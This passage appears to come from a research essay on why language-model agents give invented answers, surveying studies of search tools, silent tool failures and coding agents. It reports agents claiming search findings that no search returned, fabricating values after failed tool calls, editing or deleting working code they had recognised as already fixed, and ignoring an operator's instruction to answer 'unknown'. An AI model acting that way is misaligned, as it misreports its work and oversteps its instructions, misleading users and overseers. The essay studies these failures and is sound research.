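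Kalai and colleagues expect this, because they use scoring to explain why invented answers survive later training, and pretraining to explain where those answers come from. Pretraining is the first and longest stage, in which a model learns to predict a vast collection of text. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), Kalai and Vempala had already argued that a model which predicts text well will sometimes produce falsehoods, even under ideal conditions. The 2025 paper extends the argument by comparing the task of writing a true statement with the task of judging whether a given statement is true. Writing is at least as hard, because the writer implicitly has to judge every candidate. Under certain assumptions, the error rate in writing is at least about twice the error rate in judging.

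Birthdays are a good example because no pattern reveals a stranger's birthday. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the theory predicts that a model that has only been pretrained will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The share of facts that appear once is a good estimate of how much the model has not seen at all. When asked for a birthday it has not seen, the model produces a plausible date because it has learned what birthdays look like.

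Under the theory, invented answers are avoidable in a finished product. A program that gives stored answers to a fixed list of questions and says "I don't know" to everything else never invents anything. Later training could move a model in that direction but often doesn't, and Kalai and colleagues blame right-or-wrong scoring.

This reply answers the objection but weakens the original claim, because it implies that scoring preserves the fault, and sometimes worsens it, but is not its only source. The account of pretraining also explains errors of memory better than errors of search. An assistant that presents a database function as a session timeout has misjudged or misreported code that is in front of it, rather than tried to recall a rare fact.

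Another possible reply is that models trained without right-or-wrong rewards had other rewards that also taught them to guess. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian cite research showing that human raters tend to prefer confident answers, so a model that learns from their ratings could learn to sound sure. This is plausible, but the Tülu results don't support it very well, since learning from preferences mostly improved abstention in those models.

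### Nobody outside the labs knows the rewards

The training experiments use open models because outside researchers can retrain them or test them at different stages of training. The makers of the leading commercial models do not publish the rewards they use. They may already penalise wrong answers or combine right-or-wrong rewards with several others, so a result from a 7-billion-parameter model trained with a single reward may not apply to their models.

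OpenAI's published results on its own models are mixed. *Introducing SimpleQA*, which presented a test of short factual questions, reported that o1-preview and o1-mini declined to answer more often than GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. One might have expected the reverse, because the o1 models had more training in reasoning. OpenAI suggested that the o1 models used the extra reasoning to recognise what they did not know. Kirichenko and colleagues also got mixed results when they varied how long o1 reasoned, using a setting whose workings they could not see.

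OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* later compared two of the company's reasoning models. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of the questions and o4-mini on 1%, although their accuracy was similar. Training a model to reason therefore evidently does not have to eliminate abstention. The difference would make sense if OpenAI had started to penalise wrong answers, but the company could also have changed the training examples or the instructions.

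Those who hold the view can reply that the leaderboards are public even if the rewards are not, and that every company wants to do well on them. That is a reasonable argument about incentives, but it does not explain why the companies' models differ so much. The companies compete on many of the same leaderboards, yet their models' latest hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience range from 4% to 59%. Much of that gap probably comes from choices each company makes in its own training.

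## The view that search tools hide their failures

An agent can judge a search only by what the tool returns, no matter how a company trains the agent's model. Some researchers therefore place much of the blame on the tool, which returns its top passages whether or not any of them answers the question.

This is a minor problem for people, who can usually see at a glance that a page of results is useless. Hua and Xiao (2026) argue in *Semantics Delivery Network* that AI agents now search the web through infrastructure built for human readers. If agents invent answers because the tool doesn't report when a search fails, they should mostly stop once it does. Chandradevan and colleagues tested this prediction.

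### Building a search that is certain to fail

The search tool covered 21 million Wikipedia passages and ranked them with BM25, a long-established formula that scores a passage by the words it shares with the query, giving rare words more weight. The experiment used 257 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries, and 300 from HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from two articles. It ran each question twice, once with the full index and once without the articles that answer it.

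To avoid leftover copies of the answers, Chandradevan and colleagues selected their questions in several steps:

1. They dropped questions whose answer was yes or no, a number, a year, or a very short or long phrase.
2. They kept a question only if its source articles were in the index and contained the answer word for word.
3. They dropped answers that appeared in more than 2,000 passages, because removing them all would damage the index.
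4. They searched the full index for each question and kept it only if one of the top 20 passages came from a source article and contained the answer.
5. They deleted the source articles, searched again, and dropped the question if any of the top 50 remaining passages contained the answer.

Only 257 of 2,837 Natural Questions and 783 of 5,918 HotpotQA questions passed, and the 300 are a sample of those 783. During the test, the tool also removed any other passage that contained the answer and replaced it with the next-best passage, so that agents could not infer the deletion from a short list. A scan of all 266,969 passages that agents saw in this condition found none with an accepted answer, though agents could still have seen a passage that implied the answer in other words. The questions are also a little unusual, because the last step removes facts that many articles repeat.

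When the sources were missing, the tool returned a short message instead of passages. Chandradevan and colleagues call this a refusal, although it has nothing to do with harm. They tried five versions:

- a bare code meaning "null result"
- an empty list
- the code with an explanation that the search found nothing reliable and that the index may not contain the information
- the same explanation with advice to try another query or answer "unknown"
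- the usual passages, with a warning that they might be irrelevant

For comparison, they ran the ordinary tool, both on its own and with a line added to the system prompt telling the agent to answer "unknown" if the search results did not support an answer.

### How agents respond when the tool reports a miss

The table shows how often six of the seven agents abstained when the sources were missing, averaged over the two sets of questions. (The seventh, Claude Sonnet 4.6, ran under only some of the conditions.)

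| Agent | Ordinary tool | Ordinary tool, line in system prompt | Explained refusal | Explained refusal with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14% | 19% | 94% | 97% |
| Qwen3-32B | 31% | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 36% | 57% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2% | 14% | 3% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1% | 21% | 4% | 6% |
| Search-R1 | 0% | not run | 1% | 5% |

For the first three agents together, the explained refusal raised abstention from 24.4% to 83.7% and cut wrong answers from 64.5% to 10.5%. The line in the system prompt raised abstention only to 32.3%. With the ordinary tool, 65% of the wrong answers copied a phrase from one of the irrelevant passages. This supports the view quite directly, because the tool supplied the material for the false finds.

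Haiku's result was weaker than the average. It abstained on 80% of the HotpotQA questions but only 34% of the Natural Questions, and it answered 37% of the Natural Questions wrongly. Advising it to answer "unknown" raised its abstention rates to 92% and 70%, respectively.

The wording of the message affected abstention less than whether the passages were there. Averaged over the same three agents, the abstention rate was about 79% with either the bare code or the empty list, 84% with the explanation and 93% with the added advice. With the soft warning, which left the passages in place, it was 29%, barely above the rate with the ordinary tool. Agents will apparently use a plausible passage even when a warning labels it unreliable.

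Chandradevan and colleagues also report that refusals did not reduce accuracy on questions whose sources were present. This was inevitable, because in this part of the experiment the tool had information about which sources were missing and never refused a question that had an answer.

### Search-R1 and the searches that never happened

The other three agents mostly answered anyway. Search-R1 was never rewarded in training for answering "unknown". When refusals came with an explanation, it searched more, going from 2.9 to 4.6 searches per question on Natural Questions, and then gave a wrong answer about 94% of the time.

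In 72% of those wrong runs, the agent's reasoning described a finding that no search had returned. For example, after four straight refusals it wrote "I found out that the father of Laertes is Polonius." That is true of the Laertes in *Hamlet*, but the tool had returned nothing about him. Someone reading the reasoning to check the answer would think it had a source. Better search tools would not fix this, because the agent already had an unambiguous report that the search had failed.

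### Whether answering from memory is a fault

Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 mostly answered from memory. Under the explained refusal, they gave the right answer without a supporting passage in 39% of cases and a wrong answer in 43%. Most of the remaining runs ended without an answer. The scoring compares strings, so it may have marked some correct answers wrong because they were worded differently.

I don't think the 39% are faults under the basic prompt. That prompt told agents to answer the question "using the search tool" and to write "unknown" if they could not answer, but it did not forbid them from using what they already knew. The wrong answers are harder to excuse, since the agent had just learned that it had no evidence. Ideally the agent would say that its answer came from memory, but the test scored only a short final answer and gave no credit for this.

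Under the extra line in the system prompt, the agent "must answer unknown rather than guess" when the results contain no supporting evidence, so abstaining becomes the correct response. With this instruction, Sonnet and Opus abstained on only 17% of the questions, so they disobeyed it most of the time.

Even that much obedience reduced the number of correct answers. Opus's correct answers from memory fell from 41% to 26% of questions, while its wrong answers fell only from 51% to 47%, so it lost about four right answers for each wrong one it avoided. Sonnet did better, as its right answers fell by 3 percentage points and its wrong ones by 6. Whether Opus's trade was bad depends on whether the user wanted the fact or wanted to know what the index contains.

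It is not clear why these two models responded more to the system prompt than to the tool. Sethi and colleagues mention a training method that gives text from tools a lower priority than instructions from the operator or user. This training helps protect models from malicious instructions in web pages, but it might also make a model discount a legitimate instruction from its search tool to answer "unknown". Chandradevan and colleagues did not test this explanation.

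All the questions concern public facts, which a large model has often seen in training. Sonnet and Opus would not have seen the developer's private codebase, so they might give a refusal more weight there or invent something.

### How a tool could detect its own misses

A real search tool has no record of which answers are missing, so it has to detect a miss from its own results. The scores offer some evidence, because a passage that answers the query tends to score well above the rest, and the scores tend to be closer together when no passage answers it.

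In *Your Retriever Already Knows*, Veselý, Průšek and Franc (2026) trained small classifiers to tell successful searches from failed ones. The classifiers used 24 features of a search, most of which describe how the scores vary down the list of results, such as the gap between the first and tenth. They were tested on 14,514 queries about documents from eight fields, including physics and finance. The main measure, AUROC, is the probability that a detector rates a successful search above a failed one, so guessing gives 0.5. The classifiers reached 0.856, but the top score alone reached 0.593, so a rule such as "refuse if the best score is low" would work poorly.

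The classifiers did much worse, scoring 0.706, in a field they had not been trained on. A company would probably need to label some of its own searches before relying on a classifier. Veselý and colleagues also had a language model read the retrieved pages and judge whether they were sufficient. It scored 0.649 and was still too confident about failed searches, although a stronger model might do better. On a smaller set of Czech nuclear regulations, the same model scored 0.832, fairly close to the classifier's 0.893.

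Any detector will sometimes trigger a refusal when the answer is there. Chandradevan and colleagues limited these false refusals by choosing a threshold at which no more than 5% of answerable practice questions were refused. They then connected several detectors to the search tool. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B, with Natural Questions first and HotpotQA second.

| Detector | Misses caught | False refusals | Abstention when the sources are missing |
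|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 15% / 12% |
| Shape of the scores, 5% budget | 16% / 37% | 5% / 7% | 26% / 26% |
| Model that scores each passage against the query, 5% budget | 26% / 39% | 4% / 6% | 29% / 32% |
| Same model, 10% budget | 46% / 61% | 8% / 11% | 45% / 45% |
| Language model as judge, no budget | 61% / 71% | 28% / 34% | 54% / 57% |
| Perfect knowledge | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 91% / 97% |

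The false refusals matter more than they appear to in the table, because half of the questions in the experiment had missing sources. Suppose only 100 of a company's 1,000 questions have no answer in its index. A detector that catches 37% of misses and wrongly refuses 5% of the other questions would produce 37 correct refusals and 45 false ones. One that catches 61% of misses and wrongly refuses 28% of the other questions would produce 61 correct refusals and 252 false ones.

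False refusals lower accuracy more for some agents than for others. With the language model as judge, Haiku's accuracy on answerable HotpotQA questions fell from 54% to 45%. Qwen3-8B lost only about one percentage point, perhaps because it would have answered many of the refused questions wrongly.

Qwen3-8B abstained about as rarely when the ordinary results included scores as when they did not, so showing the agent the scores does not seem to substitute for a detector.

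### Keyword search and semantic search

Exact keyword search has an advantage over semantic search (dense retrieval) here, because it returns nothing when nothing matches. *Beyond Top-K* (Tamang, Vyas and Hazarika, 2026) compared several search methods on a 780-page financial report from an Indian state government. Five of the 51 questions had no answer in the report. An agent with exact keyword search invented no answers to these five, while semantic search led to four invented answers.

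The other results complicate the pattern. BM25 and a keyword search that ignored formatting differences each led to two invented answers. An agent that could query the dense index multiple times invented none, but it also declined to answer eight questions that had answers.

Five questions are too few to show much. Literal keyword search and dense retrieval gave different outcomes on four of them. If the two methods were equally prone to invented answers, all four differences would still point the same way by chance one time in eight. These two methods also had the most extreme results among the seven systems. Tamang and colleagues call the pattern suggestive at best. The comparison is worth repeating with a few hundred unanswerable questions.

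### Tools that fail but report success

The same problem affects tools that look up records rather than rank passages. A database or web service can return a result that looks successful but is empty, incomplete or unreadable. Sethi and colleagues measured how much it matters whether the tool flags the problem. They wrote 1,024 requests for made-up records, such as account balances and stock levels, and made every tool call fail in one of eight ways. Two came with an error status and the other six with the status "ok".

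Their main analysis covers the 688 requests for values that the tool was supposed to provide. They prompted the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to base its answer on what the tool returned. They counted an answer as dishonest if it invented a value, gave a false reason for not answering, or repeated an unusable value as if it were real.

| What the tool returned | Dishonest replies |
|---|---|
| Server error or time-out, with an error status | 0.0% |
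| Value replaced by a "redacted" marker | 45.3% |
| Corrupted value | 23.3% |
| Out-of-date or expired value | 18.6% |
| Data without the requested field | 14.0% |
| Empty result | 8.1% |
| Result cut off before the value | 3.5% |

The overall rate was 14.10%. It fell to 0.87% when the prompt required the model to state, on a line before its answer, whether the retrieval was OK or had FAILED. Only telling the model to check the result reduced the rate to 6.54%. Sethi and colleagues conclude that the model needs an explicit alternative to answering. But every tool call in their test failed, so a model that always wrote FAILED would have scored perfectly. The test needs matching cases in which the tool works.

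*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* makes a cleaner comparison by keeping the task and the point of failure the same and changing only what the tool returned. Four models fabricated an answer in 35.2% of runs with partial data, 19.8% with an empty result and 16.0% with an explicit statement that the data was unavailable. In one run, an agent received half the rows of a table and reported total revenue of 32,000, when the correct figure was 48,750. An instruction never to fabricate reduced fabrication overall, but when rows were missing the rate went from 38% to 40%. An agent that has not noticed the missing rows has no reason to think the instruction applies.

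The model also matters. Across all the faults in that study, Llama-3.1-8B fabricated in 25.9% of runs and DeepSeek-V4 in 5.5%. The type of tool fault explained about 6% of the variation in fabrication, slightly more than the model's share of about 4%, but most of the variation remained unexplained.

Some of the reported rates also depend on how researchers classify an empty result. *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (Singh, 2026) reports fabrication in 56.6% of replies from four older models, including GPT-4o. But this count includes replies such as "there is no profile data available" after the tool returned no data. When a query succeeds and returns an empty list, there are often no records to find, so some of these replies are better described as null reports based on too little evidence.

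#### How common silent failures are in real services

Li and colleagues, who found the people-search service that returned nothing for "vice_president", looked for the cause in how web services describe their inputs. Of 721,320 input fields in 2,501 published descriptions, only 15.2% had any rule that software could check, such as a list of accepted values. For the rest, a caller has to rely on a written explanation, if there is one.

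They then sent altered requests to live services from 27 vendors. When software could check the rule that a request broke, the caller received an error in all 111 cases. When the rule existed only in prose, 44 of 61 requests failed silently. Some of these failures return too many records rather than none. One service ignored a badly formatted filter for company size and returned 160,884 records, as many as with no filter. An agent could easily report these records as matches, and they would be harder to question than an empty list.

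Listing the accepted values fixed the problem in the clearest case. One field accepted at least 18 department names, but its description gave only one example. All 88 attempts to use it, by models from several companies, failed silently. After Li and colleagues added the full list to the description, none of 89 attempts failed this way. Without such a list, models reported false nulls, and in 12% of the runs that ended on an empty result they made up a figure, such as "5 to 7 million engineers" working at US companies.

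Li and colleagues disclose ties to Monid, the company whose software relayed their requests. That software also produced 110 of the 111 errors, so the perfect score mostly shows that a checker enforces its own rules. The result for the department field does not have this weakness, but it covers only one field. Similar experiments with two other vendors produced no silent empty results.

In biology, *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) reports 91 confirmed silent failures across 15 scientific databases that agents can search. It traces 52 to the databases' own programming interfaces and 25 to the software that connects those interfaces to the agent. In one kind of failure, the number of results was capped and the agent described the partial list as complete. These counts don't measure how often such failures occur, because the researchers chose their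 cases by looking for likely problems in the tools' documentation and code. That method probably also finds more faults in tools than in agents.

### When a clear error message makes things worse

Making a failure visible helps only if the message leads the agent to do something sensible. In *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, Xu and Wu (2026) gave five OpenAI models tasks in which a tool call failed but the agent could still fix the problem. When a login had expired and the message stated only the cause, the agents recovered in 82% of runs. The rate fell to 45% when the message also included a terminal command, which these agents had no way to run. GPT-6 Astra's rate fell from 75% to 6%, although it had the login tool it needed throughout.

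The effect was even larger when a service reported too many requests. The agents recovered in 6% of runs when the message advised "Wait before retrying." and in 88% when it named the call to repeat. In this simulation the repeated call worked immediately, which would not always happen with a real service. Still, an agent could easily have told a user that a task was impossible when one more call would have completed it.

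Search refusals carry a similar risk. On HotpotQA, Qwen3-8B searched an average of 4.1 times per question after the explained refusal, but only 1.7 times when the message also advised it to try another query or answer "unknown". Searching less was harmless in Chandradevan and colleagues' experiment because no query could have succeeded. In a real index, where a different query might find the answer, the same message could make the agent give up too soon.

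## The view that the request assumes there is something to find

A user's request, like an error message, can lead an agent to the wrong next step. "Fix this bug" assumes that there is a bug, and "Where is the function that ends idle sessions?" assumes that the function exists. On this view, models accept these assumptions. When told to fix a bug or list the flaws in a plan, they come up with some even if there are none, because an empty answer looks like a failure.

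A request for three citations, or for the security flaws in a program, implies that they exist. The view predicts that the same model, with the same training and tools, will more often report that it found nothing if the request makes clear that this is an acceptable answer. Most of the evidence comes from code, where testers can run a program to check that a particular bug is gone.

### Bugs that someone has already fixed

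In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026), Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues tested how coding agents handle outdated bug reports. Their test, FixedBench, uses 200 randomly chosen tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a hand-checked part of SWE-bench. For each task, they applied the developers' own fix and then gave an agent the original report, so the agent should leave the program as it is. It may add tests, comments or documentation, but any other change to the code counts as a failure.

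Software maintainers often receive reports of bugs that someone may already have dealt with. Gloaguen and colleagues cite an earlier study in which up to 49% of bug reports were duplicates.

The five models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3.5-122B. They made unnecessary changes in 35 to 65% of the tasks, even though they had a program that was ready to run and a project history in which the latest change was the fix. The tools are very unlikely to be the cause, since any agent that looked would have found the fix with them.

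Clearer evidence helped somewhat. When Gloaguen and colleagues added a ready-made test for the reported bug, the share of tasks in which Sonnet 4.6 correctly left the code alone rose from 65.0% to 72.7%. When they instead removed the project history and left the agent to install the necessary software itself, the share fell from 65.0% to 50.0%. For GPT-5.4 mini, the share was 60.5% originally, 70.0% after the first change and 52.5% after the second.

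### Four ways to ask for the same fix

Gloaguen and colleagues also varied the request. The table shows how often the two models correctly left the code alone.

| What the agent received | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| The bug report alone | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| The report and a request to edit the code | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| The report and instructions to reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
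| The same, but if the bug is not present, report that and change nothing | 80.5% | 88.5% |

For GPT-5.4 mini, the best and worst wordings were 52 percentage points apart. Letting it reason for longer made little difference. Its rate rose from 61.5% at the lowest reasoning setting to 65.8% at the highest, but the main experiment also used the highest setting and got 60.5%, so the rise could easily be noise.

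The third request is the most informative. Trying to reproduce a bug is how an agent would discover that it is gone, yet GPT-5.4 mini made more unnecessary edits with this instruction than with the bug report alone. The instruction continues with "fix the issue" and gives no guidance for an agent that can't reproduce it. The fourth request adds that guidance in one line.

The added line did not make the agents worse at fixing real bugs. On the original, unfixed versions of the tasks, Sonnet 4.6 solved 72.0% with the bug report alone and 72.5% with the fourth request, and GPT-5.4 mini solved 60.8% and 65.5%.

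Permission to report nothing does not always help this much. The search agents that Chandradevan and colleagues tested could reply "unknown", but with the ordinary search tool they mostly gave an answer anyway. The difference may be that a coding agent can run the program and see that it works, while the search agents saw only a list of plausible passages.

### Noticing the fix and editing anyway

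An agent that edits working code may have failed to detect that the code works, or it may have detected this and edited the code anyway. To tell these cases apart, Gloaguen and colleagues had GPT-5.4 read the tool calls and results from Sonnet 4.6's runs and label what happened in each run.

Sonnet 4.6 acknowledged that the bug was already fixed in 79.5% of runs with the third request and 81.0% with the fourth. But it left the code alone in only 65.5% of runs with the third request, compared with 80.5% with the fourth. So in at least 14% of runs with the third request, it recognised that there was nothing to fix and changed the code anyway. This is strong evidence for the view, because the agent had the right information in both cases and only its actions differed.

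With the bug report alone, the usual problem was instead that Sonnet 4.6 apparently never noticed the fix, which it had acknowledged in only 26% of the runs in which it made unnecessary edits. It often accepted the premise that the bug still existed without testing it. It checked the project history in 31% of these runs, compared with 64% of the runs in which it left the code alone, and tried to reproduce the bug before editing in 30%, compared with 49%.

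Most of the unnecessary edits did something other than try to repeat the fix. In 87% of the runs with unnecessary edits, the agent fixed a problem similar to the reported one, much as the coding assistant in the developer's case offers a similar function. Some of these problems may have been real, but the user had not asked about them. In 47% of those runs, the agent made a change that didn't affect what the program does.

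These percentages are approximate. Judged against hand labels for 50 runs, about 80% of the labels GPT-5.4 assigned were correct, and it assigned 75% of the labels it should have. The comparison between the third and fourth requests is more reliable than any single figure because the same model labelled both.

### What the added permission costs

The fourth request works less well when a bug is only partly fixed. To test this, Gloaguen and colleagues had a weaker model, GPT-5 nano, attempt the tasks and kept 150 of its failed fixes. They applied each one to the code and gave the agent the original bug report, so this time the agent should change something.

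| Model and request | Left alone when the fix was good | Left alone when the fix was bad |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, bug report alone | 65.0% | 70.7% |
| Sonnet 4.6, fourth request | 80.5% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, bug report alone | 60.5% | 77.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, fourth request | 88.5% | 93.6% |

The agents left bad fixes alone at least as often as good ones, whichever request they received. The rates are not strictly comparable, because the two columns come from different sets of tasks and the bad fixes belong to harder bugs. But an agent that could tell good fixes from bad ones should leave the good ones alone much more often, and none of the rows shows this.

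Much of the drop in solved tasks came from the bad fix itself. Sonnet 4.6 solved 27.3% of the same tasks without it, and GPT-5.4 mini solved 24.4%. With the bad fix in place and only the bug report to work from, they solved 8.7% and 5.3%. The agents may have taken a recent change to the relevant code as a sign that someone had already dealt with the problem, which would replace one untested assumption with another. Gloaguen and colleagues did not test this explanation.

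The 88.5% therefore overstates how well GPT-5.4 mini checks for bugs when it has permission to report nothing. Part of the gain comes from the model stopping more readily whenever a fix seems to be in place. The fourth request would still help a user who sends mostly outdated reports, but it might give worse results for a user whose project has many half-finished fixes.

FixedBench also scores only the final code, so an agent that changes nothing passes even if it doesn't tell the user that the bug is gone.

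Gloaguen and colleagues suspect that the bias towards acting comes from reinforcement learning on tasks that nearly always require a change, but they did not retrain a model to test this. Their explanation would be a special case of the view that scoring teaches models to guess. Even if they are right, the results with the fourth request mean that the models could still hold back after training, and that one line in the prompt could restore much of that restraint.

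### Reviewing a change that has no defect

In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) tested newer models on a vaguer request. Wynter used 30 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that others review before accepting, and planted defects in 25 and left five correct. Each agent had to review a pull request against the project's conventions, fix any problems the pull request introduced and keep the changes small. Three Claude models reviewed each correct pull request five times.

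| Model working alone | Left the code alone | Edited the code | Deleted the new feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 9 of 25 runs | 16 | 0 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0 | 20 | 5 |

The models edited correct code in 64 to 100% of runs, and Fable, the most capable model, was no better than the others at leaving the code alone when nothing needed changing. Its rate was 80%, lower than Sonnet's 100%, but in its other five runs it removed the feature that the pull request was supposed to add. It also changed the most lines, an average of 22 per run, compared with about 8 for each of the others.

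The phrase "any problems" allows for there being none, but the models seldom treated it that way. Wynter suggests that they treated the instruction as a sign that problems exist.

In another condition, the agents received findings from CodeAssure, a commercial program that checks code against a project's rules. CodeAssure found no problems in the five correct pull requests, and the agents left the code alone in all 75 runs. Their instructions could also explain this result, because these agents were told to fix the checker's findings, unlike those in the other condition, and there were none to fix. Wynter acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the effect of the checker from that of the instructions. Wynter also works for the company that makes CodeAssure and had configured it with the rules that the planted defects break, so it probably performed better than it would on an unfamiliar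 project.

A reviewer that comments has the opposite effect. When GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, reviewed the same correct pull requests and gave its comments to Haiku and Sonnet, each model edited the code in 12 of 15 runs.

Agents can also assume that a list of problems is complete. One of the defective pull requests broke four calls to the same function, but CodeAssure reported only one. In four of five runs, Haiku repaired only that call. Working alone, it repaired all four every time, so the request caused false nulls here, although it had prevented false finds on correct code.

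Wynter used only five correct pull requests and counted every code edit to them as unnecessary, though some may have been harmless improvements. The agents also could not compile the code or run tests, so they had less chance to confirm that it worked than the agents in FixedBench.

#### Whether agents simply edit too much

Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, provide some evidence against a simpler explanation, that coding agents change more than necessary on every task, whether or not there is a bug. They took 6,728 successful fixes by 18 models on SWE-bench Verified, removed one block of changes at a time and reran the tests. They counted a block as unneeded if the tests still passed without it.

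On average, 11% of the code blocks in an agent's fix were unneeded, compared with about 14% in the developers' own fixes for the same bugs. The agents changed more than twice as many lines overall, but most of the extra edits were tests and documentation. On a broader check, which also counts a block as needed if it has the same effect on behaviour as the developers' fix, the agents did 4.5 percentage points worse than the developers. The data therefore suggest that agents write about as much unneeded code as people do when there is a real bug, but don't show that they write less.

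The comparison with FixedBench is indirect, because Goel and colleagues used different agents and looked only at fixes that worked. Still, a general tendency to over-edit seems too weak to explain why agents so often edit code that needs no change.

### Asking a reviewer to explain and repair

The same question arises when a model only has to judge code. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models more than 700 short programming tasks, each with a correct program and a buggy one. Without running the programs, the models judged whether each one met its written requirement. One prompt asked only for yes or no. Another also asked for an explanation, and the longest asked for an explanation and a corrected program if the answer was no.

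The table shows how often each model rejected a correct program on HumanEval, one of the three collections of tasks. Jin and Chen call this a false negative, but in a search for bugs it is a false positive, because the model reports a bug that isn't there.

| Model | Yes or no | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% |
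| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% |

Asking for an explanation alone had mixed effects. With the longest prompt, all five models rejected correct programs more often than with the yes-or-no prompt, on all three collections. On MBPP, the largest collection, GPT-4o went from rejecting 35.9% of the correct programs to 87.9%.

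The longest prompt asked for the verdict first, then the explanation and fix. A model that followed this order had written no criticism before it gave its verdict, so written reasoning could not have led it to find faults. Being asked to supply a fix afterwards seems to have been enough to change the verdict, as the view predicts.

The explanations were often vague. Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations for wrong rejections and found that 48% claimed a logic error in the program, often without giving an input that would make it fail. Another 14% cited a requirement that was not in the task.

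The longest prompt did catch more bugs, but it also led the model to reject many more correct programs. On HumanEval, GPT-4o accepted four buggy programs with the yes-or-no prompt and none with the longest one, while the number of correct programs it rejected rose from 43 to 120. That tradeoff might be worthwhile where a missed bug does far more harm than an unnecessary rewrite, as with some security flaws.

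Jin and Chen then used the proposed fixes as evidence. When a model rejected a program, software ran both the original and the fix on a set of tests, and overturned the verdict if the original passed and the fix added nothing. This cut the average rate of wrong rejections from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval and from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP, but let slightly more buggy programs through. The method relies on the tests that come with each task. Teams can't expect the same improvement unless they have good tests, which they could run without asking a model.

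All five models are now old. The study also treats every reference program as correct, but if a few of those programs don't match their written requirements, some of the rejections were justified.

### Telling the reviewer to be harsh

The same problem arises when models judge research plans, which have no code to run. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,099 research proposals extracted from papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, with the results left out. It labels each proposal sound or weak according to the original reviewers' scores. Twelve models judged the proposals under two prompts. The standard prompt described weak and strong proposals and asked for a classification. The harsh prompt told the model to act as a strict senior reviewer and to answer "low" unless the proposal was clearly rigorous.

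| Prompt | Weak proposals approved | Sound proposals rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74.0% | 8.2% |
| Harsh | 19.9% | 63.8% |

On average, the harsh prompt made the models stricter without making them more accurate. The average of the share of weak proposals rejected and the share of sound ones approved was 58.9% under the standard prompt and 58.2% under the harsh one. Random guessing would give 50%. GPT-5.4 rejected every sound proposal under the harsh prompt. Claude Opus 4.6 was an exception, improving from 62.7% to 69.3%.

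The original reviewers had seen the full papers, including the results, so their scores are an imperfect measure of the proposals' quality. Ho and colleagues therefore had 12 researchers judge 327 of the proposals without seeing the results. The harsh prompt still led the models to reject about two thirds of the proposals these researchers judged sound.

This is weaker evidence of false finds than the 63.8% suggests, because the harsh prompt told the models to prefer "low" if information was incomplete or ambiguous. A model that rejected a sound but briefly described proposal may only have been following instructions. Results from the standard prompt also count against the simplest form of the view, that models look for faults in everything they review. When Ho and colleagues asked for a plain classification, the models mostly approved, even where the reviewers had found serious weaknesses.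 Models evidently lean towards whatever the request treats as normal, whether that is approval or criticism.

### Code search with no way to answer "not here"

The developer who asks where sessions expire is making a search request. Tests of code search use an answer format that assumes there is something to find: they give an agent a bug report and ask which files or functions have to change. In *MM-IssueLoc*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected 652 such reports with attached images and published the prompts for four programs that let a model explore a codebase. In *How Much Do Structural Tools Help Small Coding Agents?*, Bellam (2026) used a similar prompt to test nine small and medium-sized models on text-only reports.

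| Prompt | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| Agentless (Zhan and colleagues) | Up to ten files that "most likely need to be changed" |
| LocAgent (Zhan and colleagues) | Files and functions in order of relevance, or the "best current guess" when the tool calls run out |
| OpenHands (Zhan and colleagues) | One to ten files, with the rule "Even if uncertain, you must answer" |
| Mini-SWE-Agent (Zhan and colleagues) | One to ten files, most likely first, and a list of functions that may be empty |
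| Main prompt (Bellam) | A ranked list of locations, "most likely first" |
| Reworded prompt (Bellam) | A ranked list, "best guess first" |

None of these prompts offers "not here" as an answer. Some of the formats would accept an empty list, but it could never score. Zhan and colleagues' main measure counts an answer as correct only if it includes every file or function on the answer key, which always lists at least one. The OpenHands prompt includes the warning "Empty answers score 0" and a note that an imperfect answer can still earn partial credit. Bellam likewise gives no credit to an agent that submits nothing.

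The OpenHands prompt tells the agent to point to the nearest existing code if the fix needs a function that does not exist yet. That is sensible advice for an agent that needs somewhere to write the function, but it would be the wrong answer to the developer's question because it presents the closest match as though it were the function itself. Zhan and colleagues also omit from the answer key any function that the fix adds, since no search of the original code could find it.

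These choices are reasonable for tests in which every question has an answer, but a high score does not show what the same agent would do if the code did not exist.

A brief search found no published test in which an agent has to look through a codebase for a function or file that does not exist, but this does not show that there is none. *Agent Retrieval Bench* (2026), which covers 25 codebases, may include such a test. It reports some of its figures for a "positive benchmark", which suggests that there is also a benchmark in which no file is right.

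Such a test would not be hard to build. To test code completion, *SpecAgent* (2025) used a software agent to recreate codebases as they might have looked before someone wrote a particular function. The agent removed the function and the calls, imports and documentation that mentioned it, while keeping the rest of the program working. A tester could create a matched pair by asking where the function is, once with the original codebase and once with the stripped one.

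## The view that models search too little and overlook gaps

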